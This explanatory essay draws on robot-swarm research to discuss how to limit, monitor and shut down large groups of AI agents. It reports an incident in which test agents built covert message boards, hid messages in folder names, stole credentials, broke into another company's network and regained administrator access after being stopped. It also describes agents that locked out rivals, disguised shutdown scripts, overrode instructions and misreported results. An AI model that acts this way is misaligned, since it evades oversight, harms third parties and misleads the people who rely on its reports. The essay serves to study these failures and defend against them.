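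At a range of 10 cm, a robot in this arena has an average of 1.6 neighbours. A robot that finds the red site may therefore have no robot nearby to contradict it, and any robot that passes by will receive few other messages. With global messaging, the same robot receives messages from 49 robots that favour blue and gives up red within seconds. Its own messages also compete with all of theirs, because each robot reads only one of the messages it receives.

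The simplest of Talamali's four models describes this competition. In it, robots switch as soon as they read a message, without visiting the site first. Let X be the number of robots that support red, Y the number that support blue, and q_r and q_b the qualities of the two sites:

dX/dt = P_e q_r Y + [P_m Y/(1 + P_m Y)] q_r X − [P_m X/(1 + P_m X)] q_b Y

The first term counts blue supporters that discover red for themselves, the second counts blue supporters that red supporters convert, and the third counts red supporters that switch back to blue. P_e is the rate at which a robot comes across a site. P_m is the rate at which any two robots come within range of each other, and it grows with the square of the range. The fractions in brackets cannot exceed 1, so a lone supporter of red can convert only a limited number of robots, however many are listening.

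The following rates apply when one robot supports red and 49 support blue. They are based on the site qualities from the experiment and the constants used for one set of Talamali's graphs.

| Robots per unit of time | Range 10 cm | Range 50 cm |
|---|---|---|
| Discover red for themselves | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Converted to red | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Won back by blue | 0.9 | 12.9 |
| Net change in support for red | +4.5 | −7.2 |

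The longer range hardly helps red, but it lets blue win robots back about 14 times as fast. Red grows from any starting number at 10 cm, but at 50 cm, which the simulations treat as full contact, it grows only once it has about 19 of the 50 robots.

### When a short range helps

The result depends on a small minority having better information than a large majority. The disadvantage of a long range disappears when the two groups are about equal in size or when the change is obvious to the majority. When the swarm's chosen site vanished, its supporters soon measured a quality of zero and stopped signalling, and the swarm always switched to another site.

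The robots' sensors also have to be unreliable. With perfect sensors, simulated robots did best with no communication at all, because each could find the best site alone. With noisy sensors, isolated robots could not agree on the best site and needed a few neighbours to correct their errors. A very short range slowed the swarm down, so an intermediate range worked best. Crowding more robots into the same arena had the same effect as a longer range, because the effect depends on how many neighbours each robot has.

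Wider communication is better when information only has to spread quickly and no vote is needed. Even in the voting task, a new discovery spread fastest at long range when it spread at all, which was rare. At short range it usually spread, but slowly.

AI agents might not behave like the robots. A Kilobot reads one message at a time, whereas a language model can read 50 and pick out the one with better evidence. But most of Anthropic's hidden-profile groups failed to use evidence that only one member held. Talamali and colleagues also found the pattern when robots followed the majority of their neighbours, which is closer to how many language models respond to a list of opinions.

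A short communication range protects a minority opinion whether it is right or wrong. Among the Kilobots, a correct minority had the advantage because each robot had to inspect a site before recommending it. The robots' messages gave a site's location but not its quality, so one robot's bad measurement could not spread.

Agents often pass on conclusions instead of the evidence behind them. In *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, Kozobarich describes the AI Village, a long-running experiment in which agents running on different companies' models share a group chat and documents. The agents offered the charity Heifer International a tool for checking eligibility for benefits, and the charity sent a polite and probably automated rejection. The agents recorded the reply as a sign that the tool was useful. By the end of the campaign, they were telling people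 that the charity's teams used the tool to check more than 100 million potential beneficiaries. Passing on the email itself would have made the exaggeration much easier to catch.

### Charging robots for messages

Another way to limit a robot's influence is to charge it for each message. In *Robot swarms neutralize harmful Byzantine robots using a blockchain-based token economy*, Strobel, Pacheco and Dorigo (2023) had swarms estimate what share of a floor's tiles were white. Sending an estimate cost a robot 40 tokens. A shared program refunded the tokens if the estimate was within 20 percentage points of the swarm's current figure, and divided the tokens of rejected robots among the rest. All robots also received a small allowance, but less and less often. A robot that kept sending wrong values soon ran out of tokens. When nine of the 24 robots always reported that no tiles were white, the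 swarm's median error stayed below 2.2 percentage points.

The system does not work if most robots are faulty. It would also be weaker if anyone could add robots to the swarm, because an attacker could run one robot under several identities. In one run, two honest robots sent inaccurate estimates before they had seen much of the floor, and earned much less than the others from then on.

More seriously, the program rewards agreement with the group. The first robot to report Talamali's red site would lose its tokens, because its message would differ from everyone else's. Strobel and colleagues used a floor that never changed, and acknowledge that a changing one would require more sophisticated rules. *A blockchain-based information market to incentivise cooperation in swarms of self-interested robots* (Van Calck, Pacheco and colleagues, 2023) extends the idea to robots with different owners,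 which would buy and sell information. Their situation is closer to that of AI agents working for rival companies.

### Message rates and reading rights

SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, argues that AI agents need limits and controls especially because of the problems that arise when they interact. The simplest such limit is a cap on how often an agent may send a message or use a shared service. A cap should prevent failures like the flooded job queue, and it blocks little useful work when most of the requests are useless.

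A cap on the number of messages is less effective against harmful ideas. A limit of one message per agent per hour would have allowed the July board's first 76 members at most 456 messages in six hours, instead of 1,953. But a single message gave the whole board working Hugging Face credentials.

Delaying messages may be more useful than counting them. If other agents could read a message only an hour after it was posted, a monitor would have time to examine it first. Every useful exchange would also take an hour longer, which would badly slow agents repairing a program together but hardly affect agents that only need to share results once a day. Strobel's robots worked with a similar delay. Their shared record added new entries at most once every 15 seconds, which did no harm because the robots did not need the record to steer.

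Limits on who may read whom slow the spread of both errors and discoveries. In the whale-welfare experiment, far fewer agents adopted the idea when its first supporter could contact only one other agent. How much such limits hinder the work depends on how much the agents need from one another. In Anthropic's search for security flaws, for example, the 45 agents shared a forum and reviewed one another's findings.

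| Claude Mythos Preview | Flaws found | Tokens used | Flaws per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent agents | 21 | 6.5 million | 3.2 |
| 45 agents with a forum | 266 | 27 million | 9.9 |
| The same 45, counting only the core code | About 133 | 27 million | About 5 |

The last row is the fairer comparison, because Anthropic had told the independent agents to search only the core code of each project. Anthropic and Anderson both consider the two methods about equally productive there. Forbidding contact would therefore have reduced productivity per token only slightly in that part of the code. The group's larger total came partly from its freedom to search wherever flaws seemed easy to find. Independent agents with the same freedom might have done as well, but Anthropic does not report such a test.

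Contact was more valuable to the July agents. Anderson points out that they used attack methods others had posted, and that the attack might have failed without those methods. This gives overseers a reason to separate agents, but separation can also keep a developer's agents from sharing methods that help with legitimate work.

### How large a group should be

Smaller groups are easier to watch, and their members interfere with each other less. Anthropic varied the size of its game-building teams from 10 to 80 agents and let each team work for 12 hours. It measured how many pull requests (proposed code changes) each team merged into the game and how much agents worked on files that others had written.

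Larger teams of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 agents merged a much smaller share of their changes. The 80-agent teams opened 876 pull requests with Sonnet 4.6 and 980 with Opus 4.6 but merged few of them, often because the changes conflicted. Teams running on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, but mainly because the typical agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents shared a lot of code and still merged most of their work. All the games were bad, so limiting team size would have done little harm here. It might do more harm with models that coordinate as well as Sonnet 5.

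Davenport (2026), in *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, wants governments to go much further and outlaw large swarms. Davenport, who has co-written a book on AI agents and does not oppose them in general, argues that they need a person to check their work. People can do this for "perhaps fewer than ten" agents, but nobody can follow everything that a larger group does. Davenport also cites Google DeepMind researchers who draw on the economist Elinor Ostrom's work on shared resources. They regard ease of monitoring as the most important condition for governing such resources successfully. They hope that agents will monitor one another but admit that nobody has yet worked out how, and Davenport thinks people have to do the monitoring.

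The July incident supports Davenport's concern about monitoring, since OpenAI's staff had several warnings and did not understand them. The limit of ten has less support, because it is an estimate of what a person can follow, and overseers can also monitor a population through measurements that don't require reading every message. A ban would also prevent valuable work. Davenport's own examples include about 10,000 OpenAI agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics, although OpenAI could not rule out that they had benefited from a researcher's private data.

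A ban on large teams might not have applied to the July test, because OpenAI had meant those agents to work alone. An effective law would have to count all the agents that can affect one another, whatever their developer intended.

### Identity and reputation

Records of past accuracy are useful only if agents know who wrote each message. Reliable identities also make it harder for an agent to impersonate another or to present its own opinion as the opinion of several agents. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), Chan and colleagues propose shared technical systems outside the agents. Some would link actions to the agent that took them and to its user. Others would shape how agents interact, or detect harmful actions and help undo them.

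Kozobarich's account suggests why the agents' own checks are not enough. In the study *Agents of Chaos*, two agents correctly rejected an attempt to manipulate them. But both relied on the same sign of identity, which an attacker might have controlled, and each treated the other's agreement as independent confirmation.

Good records do not help if agents doubt them. In a game at the AI Village, agents secretly rolled a die each day to decide who would be a saboteur. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 revealed in the group chat that it was a saboteur, then denied it. Another agent produced the log with the time of the message, but the saboteur insisted that the others had confused its private memory with the chat. Some agents could not find the message, and the agent that had first noticed the confession apologised for spreading unverified information. An automatic check of the log would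 have settled the matter.

Reputation systems have drawbacks. A newcomer has no record, so a strict system would ignore its discoveries. If others often reject an agent for disagreeing, it may stop disagreeing, and Strobel's tokens would encourage this. Anthropic notes that an agent can be copied or given a new purpose at any time. If a copy starts with a clean record, a bad reputation has little effect. Attaching the record to the person or company running the agent would solve that problem but reduce their privacy.

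### Separate workspaces

Agents with separate computers and files cannot overwrite or disable one another's work. Anthropic showed what can happen without this separation when it told three copies of a model to translate the same program into three different programming languages on a shared machine, and did not tell them about each other. The agents soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose. They locked one another's accounts, wrote programs that repeatedly shut down their rivals' work, and disguised their own software as harmless or as belonging to someone else.

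Newer models often ended the conflict better. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour trials of this kind for each model, and 98% of those with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. In most trials with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the conflict ended by force or did not end at all. But some Mythos agents had locked the others out before making peace. Separate copies of the program would have prevented the damage, though a person would then have had to choose among three versions at the end. That seems a small burden, since somebody had given the agents incompatible instructions.

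Separating agents has greater drawbacks when they are building one thing together. The teams running on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided conflicts by dividing up the files, but this gave them fewer chances to improve one another's code. A common compromise is to let agents work on separate branches and merge the branches only after a check.

Google DeepMind researchers have proposed separation on a much larger scale. In *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), Tomašev and colleagues use the term "sandbox economies" for markets in which agents trade with one another, and ask how easily the effects of these markets should pass into the human economy. According to Baronchelli's *Who governs the swarm?* (2026), they warn that such an economy will otherwise emerge by accident and spill over into the human one. In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev and colleagues suggest that very general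 abilities may first appear in groups of agents with complementary skills. They therefore propose that agents trade inside sealed or partly sealed markets, with audits, reputations and human oversight.

The proposals address a problem that tests on single agents miss. But an agent in a fully sealed market can't book a real flight. Each connection to the outside world makes the market more useful but can also let mistakes spread beyond it, so much depends on what the operators allow through and how well they check it.

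### Agreed protocols

Agents can also avoid conflicts by agreeing on rules, such as who may edit a file or how often to use a queue. Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents could settle such questions, but says that whether it works would depend on the agents' instructions and motives and on how readily the model cooperates. In the game project, assigning roles to teams or putting one agent in charge made little difference.

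Agents that make their own rules can also spend more time on the rules than on their work. Kozobarich describes an experiment in which the political scientist Andy Hall had agents write a constitution to guide their policy recommendations. The constitution grew from 200 words to nearly 10,000, and the agents spent more time discussing procedure than policy. At the AI Village, agents raising money for Doctors Without Borders put more effort into proving that the campaign was genuine than into finding donors. A short list of rules written by a person would avoid much of this, but it might not fit unexpected situations.

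An agreement between agents may also go against the people they work for. In several of the translation trials, Mythos 5 agents agreed to hold a contest for the fastest version. The agent working in Rust looked for a test that would appear neutral but it would probably win. The losers accepted the result and abandoned their own instructions. The contest ended the fighting, but no user had approved it.

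Agents may break even a good rule if they gain by doing so. Bariach and Law (2026), in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, imagine 100 fishing captains who receive a warning about whales. Ninety turn back, and the ten who carry on return with a full catch. Next time, fewer captains will obey. Bariach and Law use the term "unruly swarms" for populations whose behaviour cannot be predicted by aligning agents one at a time. They consider training safe agents essential, but want equal effort put into the conditions and incentives under which agents interact.

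The boats are an invented example, but the general point is supported by Willis and colleagues' simulations, in which groups did badly once users copied whoever earned the most. Enforcement is harder to arrange. Baronchelli, who also worked on the naming-game experiments, expects that a few platforms will govern their own agents tightly and that nobody will be able to settle disputes between platforms. Baronchelli would rather divide these powers among several institutions, as markets do, and asks whether a person harmed by the combined actions of many agents could reach someone with the authority to put it right.

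### A limit made of software

Physics limits the range of a Kilobot's infrared signal, and nothing in the robot's program attempts to extend it, whereas an AI agent's range depends on what its software permits. Two agents can communicate through any place that both can read and write, even if it was meant for something else. The July agents communicated through folder names in a package store, and Anthropic's sellers through prices on a public board.

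Software can also limit a robot's range. Strobel's robots communicated by Wi-Fi, which reached several metres, so to keep contact local, each robot accepted connections only from robots that its infrared sensors detected within about 10 cm. One faulty robot could not bypass this rule, because the others would still refuse to connect, but two faulty robots that both ignored it could communicate across the arena. AI agents that are trying to communicate with each other could likewise both ignore such a rule, so something outside them has to enforce it.

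| Limit | How agents could get round it | A version that is harder to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Message rate | Using a channel that nobody counts | A cap on writing to any shared service, or on each agent's total computing budget |
| Who may read whom | Leaving traces in a shared file or store | Shared material that agents can read but not change |
| Group size | Finding agents outside the official team | A cap on how many agents use the same services |
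| Identity and reputation | Starting again under a new name | A label that the platform adds to everything an agent writes |
| Separate workspaces | Using a service that several workspaces share | A separate copy of every service |
| Agreed protocols | Ignoring them | Software that blocks an action that breaks the rule |

The versions in the last column have their own drawbacks. Agents with a small computing budget have less time to organise, but they also cannot finish long tasks. Agents that can only read a package store cannot upload a file that a colleague needs. Even reading may leave a trace, for example if the store displays which packages other agents have recently requested. Labels help investigators trace a message but do not prevent anyone from sending it.

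Dividing a population into parts that share nothing may be the most reliable approach, because the overseer does not have to predict which channel agents will use. If 20,000 agents taking a test all use one store, a message there can reach any of them. With 100 separate stores, each serving 200 agents, it can reach at most 199 others. The developer has to run more stores, and agents in one part cannot benefit from discoveries in another, but a test of individual ability does not need them to.

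This works only if the parts are actually separate. Agents with access to the open internet can meet on any website that lets them write, as some have already done on a third party's wiki. It also would not keep groups from forming. The July agents started two boards independently, so 100 stores might well have produced many small boards. But an agent that found working credentials could have shared them with at most 199 others, and each of the other groups would have had to find its own.

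## Stopping the group: shutdown in robot swarms and among AI agents

Dividing a population into separate parts keeps a harmful message from reaching every agent, but the agents that have already read it keep working until an overseer stops them. An overseer can stop a group in at least four ways, though the term "kill switch" suggests a single button, and what remains afterward depends on the method.

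| Kind of stop | With robots | With AI agents | What can survive it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halting every member | Broadcasting a command to switch off or come home | Ending every run of the model | Files, passwords and programs that the agents left behind |
| Removing some members | Switching off or collecting faulty robots | Ending the runs of coordinators or intruders | The other members, which may take over the work |
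| Cutting the channel | Switching off the radio | Closing the service that carries the messages | Members that work alone or find another channel |
| Erasing shared memory | Resetting the values that robots have passed on | Deleting shared files and messages | Members' own copies, and whatever the model learned in training |

### Bringing a swarm to a safe stop

*A checklist for safe robot swarms* (Hunt and Hauert, 2020) lists ten questions that engineers should answer before they deploy a swarm. The first four are whether the use is ethical, whether it is legal, whether anyone can analyse a failure afterwards, and whether users can step in to prevent unwanted behaviour. The other six cover physical harm, harmful behaviour and hacking, with one question on each for the single robot and one for the swarm. The swarm needs separate questions because a group can be dangerous even when each robot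 is harmless alone. For example, warehouse robots that each stop in a harmless place might together block an exit.

Hunt and Hauert apply the list to an imagined swarm of 100 floating "bubblebots" that measure pollution in a harbour and show their readings with coloured lights. An operator on the harbourside can broadcast a stop message, and the robots go to one part of the harbour for collection. A robot with a broken sensor or motor turns itself off. Each robot might also keep a short recording of what it sensed and sent, like an aircraft's flight recorder, so that engineers can work out what went wrong.

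Somebody therefore has to design and test the stopping behaviour. Elsewhere in the checklist, Hunt and Hauert warn that the bubblebots could damage boats if they all gathered in one place, and they propose safeguards against crowding. A stop command that calls 100 robots to the same area conflicts with those safeguards, so engineers would have to test the two together.

The stop command also has to reach every robot. If each robot in a swarm of 100 has a 2% chance of missing a message, all of them will receive it only 13% of the time, and on average two will keep working. Sending the message three times raises the chance of reaching them all to more than 99.9% if the misses are independent, but a robot with a broken receiver will miss every repeat. A safer design makes each robot stop by itself unless it keeps receiving a signal to continue, though ordinary radio interference will then sometimes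 stop a healthy swarm.

### Robots that block the way

Switching off a faulty robot frees a swarm that the robot would otherwise hold in place. But O'Keeffe found that robots switched off where they stand can also cause problems.

The simulated robots collected resources for 15 minutes in an arena ten metres square. In one version, three corridors, each two metres wide, separated their base from the resources. Worn robots either drove back to base for repair or replacement, or shut down on the spot while a new robot set off from the base. The shut-down robots soon obstructed the corridors, sometimes completely. They also formed clusters in the open arena. Working robots had to steer around a shut-down robot, so they spent longer near it and were more likely to break down there. Each one that did made the obstacle larger.

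The table shows how much more the swarms collected when worn robots drove home than when they shut down in place. These robots knew their own positions.

| Robots | Open arena, same detector | Open arena, best-timed shutdown | Corridors, same detector | Corridors, best-timed shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | +64% | −6% | +76% | −16% |
| 10 | +110% | −3% | +65% | −1% |
| 20 | +137% | +6% | +96% | +20% |

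The "same detector" columns exaggerate the harm of blocking. O'Keeffe's detector reports wear early, which suits a robot that still has to drive home but wastes working time if the robot shuts down at once. In the "best-timed" columns, an ideal detector shut robots down at the most favourable level of wear, and most of the difference disappeared. That comparison favours shutdown, because the robots that drove home still had the imperfect detector. Even so, driving home kept a clear advantage with 20 robots in corridors, where a dead robot is most likely to block others.

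O'Keeffe also tested robots that could find their position only through a chain of neighbours leading back to the base. A robot whose sensor range dropped too far could strand the robots that depended on it, and removing a robot from the group can do the same.

A stopped AI agent may still hold something that others need, even though it takes up no floor space. In July, one team hesitated over a missing file because the only agent with permission to change it had stopped responding. Software that halts an agent should therefore release any files and equipment the agent has reserved. It could also give the agent a minute to finish or undo its current change, much as O'Keeffe's robots get time to drive home. This suits an agent with an accidental fault, but one that is attacking someone could use the minute to pass on a stolen password. Some July agents had already arranged for information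 to reach the board after their runs ended.

### Commands that come too early

A swarm may also need time before it can respond well to an order. *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Swarms in the Presence of Latency* (Walker, Nunnally and colleagues, 2012) introduced the term neglect benevolence for situations in which an operator should let the swarm settle before giving it a new command. In the study, operators had to guide a swarm to targets despite a communication delay. The delay made the swarm harder to control, but a display that predicted its movements helped. Walker and colleagues also found evidence of neglect benevolence, which operators exploited through two equally successful strategies.

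Suppose a swarm splits to pass on both sides of a wall, and each robot gathers by moving towards the robots it can see. If the operator orders the robots to gather while the wall still separates them, they form two groups and stay apart. If the operator had waited another minute, the same order would have produced one group. *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms* formally defines this benefit of waiting and examines how an operator could calculate the best moment to intervene. *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing* considers how an operator should time the command to switch a swarm from one goal to another, since the earliest possible command is not always the best.

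These studies concern new orders to a working swarm, and an emergency stop is different. Robots that only have to switch off their motors do not need to settle first, though robots that have to find their way to a collection point might. The right time to stop AI agents also depends on what they are doing. If an overseer halts a team halfway through moving a customer database, some records may be in the old place, some in the new one and some in neither. Waiting ten minutes would be wiser if the work is harmless and nearly done, but a mistake if the agents are spreading a harmful practice, because such a group will not settle soon enough on its own, if it settles at all. Programmers can avoid much of this dilemma by dividing changes into steps that either finish completely or have no effect, so that a halt at any moment is safe.

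### What happened when parts of the July group stopped

The July incident includes all four kinds of stop, although OpenAI did not plan the earliest ones and has not explained another.

When OpenAI took the overloaded package store offline on 5 July, it kept a copy of the contents and cancelled the agents' credentials. The rebuilt store came online at 01:16 UTC on 6 July with none of the old messages and no shared login for new agents. OpenAI records the next message between agents at 16:01 on 8 July, about 63 hours later. The agents had switched from putting messages in files to putting them in the names of folders, which they could create without logging in.

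This was a poor test of erasing a group's memory, because the erasure was a side effect of repairing the store. Still, it is clear why the repair did not last. OpenAI had removed the messages and one way of writing them, but the reasons for writing them remained. The agents that started the new boards did not need the old messages, because they ran on a model that had trained while the earlier board existed, many of them had impossible tasks, and they all shared a store again.

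The second stop came around the start of 12 July, when many agents' runs ended at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues found that these agents came from two batches that had started at different times, and do not know why the runs ended together. By that morning, all the central coordinators they had identified in the attack were gone, and activity against Hugging Face had dropped considerably.

We cannot tell from the record how much of the drop came from losing the leaders, because many ordinary members had disappeared too, and the researchers also attribute the drop to the attack's failure to turn up anything useful about the grader. The attack also continued after the drop. According to OpenAI's timeline, agents collected passwords from Hugging Face servers in four regions on the afternoon of 12 July, entered the company's private network that night and downloaded its private code shortly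 before one in the morning. The attack stopped on 13 July, when Hugging Face cut off the agents' access.

Some of the agents' tools could also remain after the agents were stopped. On Hugging Face's servers, agents had installed a script that checked a public dataset for new commands every five seconds. If the agent that installed the script had been stopped, any other agent that could write to the dataset could still have used it. On OpenAI's side, agents had left a signing key, and code for using it, in a part of the store that anyone could read. On 19 July, agents running on a different experimental model found the key and code and made themselves administrators again.

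Only then did OpenAI stop the agents deliberately.

| Date (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 July, 12:03 | A security tool raises an alert |
| 19 July, 17:37 | Staff begin to stop the running tests |
| 20 July | Staff disable 311 repositories that agents used for messages, remove 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and block the test from starting again |
| 23 July | Staff report that all work with the main model's family has stopped, and lock down the weights |
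| 25 July | OpenAI ends all training and use of the main model and of models derived from it |
| 29 July | Staff find one more version from the family, in light use, and shut it down |

In the five and a half hours before staff began to stop the tests, agents read 956 passwords and other secrets from OpenAI's own systems and took control of a machine outside their sandbox. Staff then needed until 29 July to stop every agent, because they first had to find them all. Hunt and Hauert's operator has 100 robots in an enclosed harbour and can count them as they come in. A company that runs many versions of a model for many purposes needs an up-to-date list of what is running to know whether it has stopped everything.

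### The 30-minute rule

On 27 June, on-call staff let the test continue even after responders had found a message board. In effect, somebody had to show that stopping was necessary. For its most severe alerts, OpenAI now requires staff to pause the activity unless they can show that the alert is false.

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that staff must be notified within 30 minutes of the monitoring tools detecting something and then have 30 minutes to decide, so up to an hour may pass between detection and a pause. OpenAI is also building tools that can halt every test of a certain type, or every test with a certain kind of agent, at once. Another planned system would end a test if nobody answers the page, on the same principle as a robot that stops when it no longer receives a signal to continue. The company says its goal is fully autonomous shutdown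 for severe problems.

To see how much a delay matters, suppose a group grows exponentially from 1 agent to 50 in four hours. This is a little slower than the July board, which had 53 agents after three hours. Fifty is about 2^5.6, so the group doubles about every 240/5.6 ≈ 43 minutes and grows by a factor of 2^(t/43) in t minutes.

| Delay | Growth | A group of 50 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 1.6 times | About 81 |
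| One hour | 2.7 times | About 133 |
| Five and a half hours | Over 200 times | Over 10,000 |

Real growth slows, as the July board's did after its first three hours, so the last row is not a forecast. The first two rows suggest that an hour's delay is tolerable if all that matters is how many agents staff have to stop.

Damage can happen much faster than recruitment, though. On 11 July, an agent first obtained secrets from a Hugging Face server at 04:38, and credentials from the company's systems were on the message board by 05:04. A pause 30 minutes after the first disclosure would have come four minutes too late to keep the credentials from the other agents. The rule can prevent this kind of harm only if the alert comes earlier, such as when agents begin to look for passwords.

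Autonomous shutdown would save most of the hour, but nobody could dismiss a false alarm before the work stopped. Anyone who learned what triggers the alarm, including a competing agent, could also use it to stop the group.

### The cost of halting useful work

Most agents in a large population are probably doing what someone asked them to do, and stopping the whole group interrupts them too. OpenAI paused training for two weeks after the incident. Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful behaviour) was still on hold in late August. The company described the cost and delay to its research as significant.

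Whether a pause is worthwhile depends on three quantities. Let p be the chance that an alert is real, H the harm that a pause would prevent and C the cost of pausing for nothing. On average, pausing is better if:

p × H > (1 − p) × C

This is the same as p > C/(C + H). If the harm would be 100 times the loss from a needless pause, staff should pause whenever the alert has more than about a 1% chance of being real. If it would be only three times the loss, the threshold is 25%. OpenAI's rule fits the first case, a severe alert about an agent that might be breaking into another company, but it would be a poor rule for an agent that may have formatted a report wrongly.

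Overseers can also reduce C by pausing only one kind of test, or by saving an agent's state and resuming the run later. Saving an agent's state is easier than stopping a drone in mid-air, since the state consists largely of text and files. But a saved run may be of little use after two weeks if the files it was working on have changed.

OpenAI is also trying to reduce the need for group stops by training models to stop by themselves. Its graders now reward models for recognising that a task is broken, asking for clarification or stopping safely. Most of the discussion on the July board concerned tasks that no model had ever solved, so this training might have removed much of the group's reason to form. It would help less with agents that join a group for other reasons.

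### Letting agents stop one another

Other agents could react to a faulty agent faster than people could, and swarm engineers have proposed that robots isolate their faulty neighbours. But Anthropic's translation trials, in which agents with conflicting goals shared a machine, give reason to be cautious about giving agents this power.

The agents locked accounts and shut down rival programs with the same tools that an overseer would use to stop the group. They also found ways around one another's stops. An Opus 4.6 agent planned to have its Rust program report that it was written in TypeScript, so that the TypeScript agent's watchdog would leave it alone. An Opus 4.8 agent gave its shutdown script an innocent name and a new random label for each use, so that the others could not find and kill it.

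Anthropic sorted the four-hour trials into four outcomes: force, where one agent locked out the rest; passivity, where all but one gave up; a truce that every agent accepted; and no resolution.

| Model | How the trials ended |
|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | Mostly by force or not at all, with dozens unresolved after four hours |
| Opus 4.8 | Mostly settled within two hours |
| Mythos Preview | Mostly settled within two hours; in some trials, agents used force and then reversed it |
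| Mythos 5 | 98% in a truce, in some cases after a lockout |

In many of the successful trials, agents apologised, removed their harmful code and asked a person to decide. This is close to what an overseer would want, but it happened after the damage was done. Anthropic notes that the more capable models were also good at locking others out, so they were not simply more restrained. One Mythos Preview agent considered withdrawing its rivals' access, and weighed the possible harm to real colleagues against a conflict that might otherwise never end.

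The experiment was a harsh test because it gave every agent administrator rights and instructions that contradicted the others'. An agent that had no task of its own, and could pause others but not delete their work, would have less reason to abuse its position. Giving every member the power to pause others is harder to defend, because in a group like the one in July, the majority could use it against the few that refused.

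### Agents that do not wait for permission

Some stops work only if the agents accept them. Researchers call an agent corrigible if it accepts correction, including being switched off. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) proves that a group may not be corrigible even if every agent in it is.

The analysis starts from an older model with one agent and one person. The agent can act, switch itself off, or wait and let the person decide. The person knows what the action is worth but sometimes chooses wrongly. The person approves an action worth u with probability e^(u/β)/(e^(u/β) + 1), where a higher β means more mistakes. When β is 1, the person approves an action worth 1 only 73% of the time.

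The agent does not know u, but estimates it as μ, with normally distributed uncertainty of standard deviation σ. Agrawal and colleagues show that the agent prefers to wait when μ lies between −σ²/2β and σ²/2β. If σ and β are both 1, for example, it waits when its estimate is between −0.5 and 0.5. The agent therefore defers to the person when it is uncertain, but not when it is confident and its overseer is error-prone.

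In their example, two agents each control an advertising campaign, and one manager oversees both. Each agent can launch its campaign, which overrides the manager's kill switch, wait for the manager's decision, or scrap the campaign. Each values its own campaign at 0.48 and the other's at −0.48. If both campaigns run, the total value is 40% of the first campaign's plus 60% of the second's. These are the expected results, with agent 1's estimate first in each cell:

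| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 scraps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 launches | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| Agent 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| Agent 1 scraps | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If the other agent has scrapped its campaign, each agent prefers to wait, since waiting gives it 0.49 rather than 0.48. By this test, both are corrigible. But if both are waiting, agent 1 can raise its expected result from 0.39 to 0.41 by launching. Once it does, agent 2 can raise its own from 0.03 to 0.10 by launching too. With both campaigns running, neither agent gains by changing its choice alone, and no other combination in the table has this property. Each agent launches because waiting would allow the manager to run only the other's campaign, which the waiting agent expects to lose money.

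The proof depends on having two agents that choose at the same moment, cannot communicate, and share one imperfect overseer. If the value of two actions together is the sum of their separate values, corrigible agents stay corrigible in groups of any size. If the agents know every value and the overseer never makes a mistake, waiting is never worse than acting. The example also uses estimates very close to the limit of 0.5, so tiny differences decide the result. However, Agrawal and colleagues report that the problem appears with many other ways of combining the values, and they consider it the normal case.

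Communication might help. An earlier version of the paper describes two countries whose AI systems detect the same cyber threat. Each country gets 6 points if both systems wait for approval and 3 if both act immediately, and in either case neither system would do better by changing its choice alone. A credible promise to wait could lead both systems to wait. But agents that can make promises can also mislead each other, and the July agents used communication to encourage one another to act.

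The paper has no experiments with language models, which may not weigh their options in this way. It assumes that an agent can override the switch, and its most practical lesson comes from that assumption. If an overseer can cut the power to the computers, it does not matter whether the agents would rather wait. Keeping such a switch out of the agents' reach is difficult. On 19 July, agents gained full control of a computer cluster that supported OpenAI's sandboxes. They also read secrets, including credentials for sensors belonging to the company's security monitoring tool.

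### Whether stopping groups makes later ones harder to stop

Anderson also warns that any process that removes groups of agents will favour those that are hardest to remove. The survivors will tend to be more secretive and persistent, and therefore, Anderson argues, more ambitious. Anderson's example is the first message board, which OpenAI cleared and agents later rebuilt.

As an invented example, suppose that 90 groups of agents communicate openly and ten secretly. A search finds and ends 90% of the open groups but only 30% of the secret ones. Nine open groups and seven secret ones remain, so the secret share has risen from 10% to 44%. A second search with the same success rates raises it to about 84%. The typical remaining group is now harder to find, but only about six of the original 100 groups are left. Anderson's argument is a reason to improve the search after each round rather than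 to stop searching.

The effect also builds up only if later groups inherit something from the survivors. If every new group starts from scratch, nine in ten will again be open. The July board does not fit this well, because its founders were new agents rather than survivors of the earlier board. Anderson also writes that OpenAI cleared that board without detecting it, although responders had come across it on 27 June. The step from persistence to ambition is the weakest part of the argument, since Anderson acknowledges that the July group stayed focused on its test.

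However, inheritance is possible through training. The main July model may be an example, and future models will probably be trained on accounts of the incident. Anderson does not expect one incident to have a large effect but thinks repeated ones could make such groups more likely. A developer can reduce this inheritance by keeping records of runaway groups out of training and by retiring models that learned from them, as OpenAI did when it locked away the main model's weights. Groups can also inherit what earlier agents leave behind. The agents that regained administrator access on 19 July ran on a different model but got their keys from the store.
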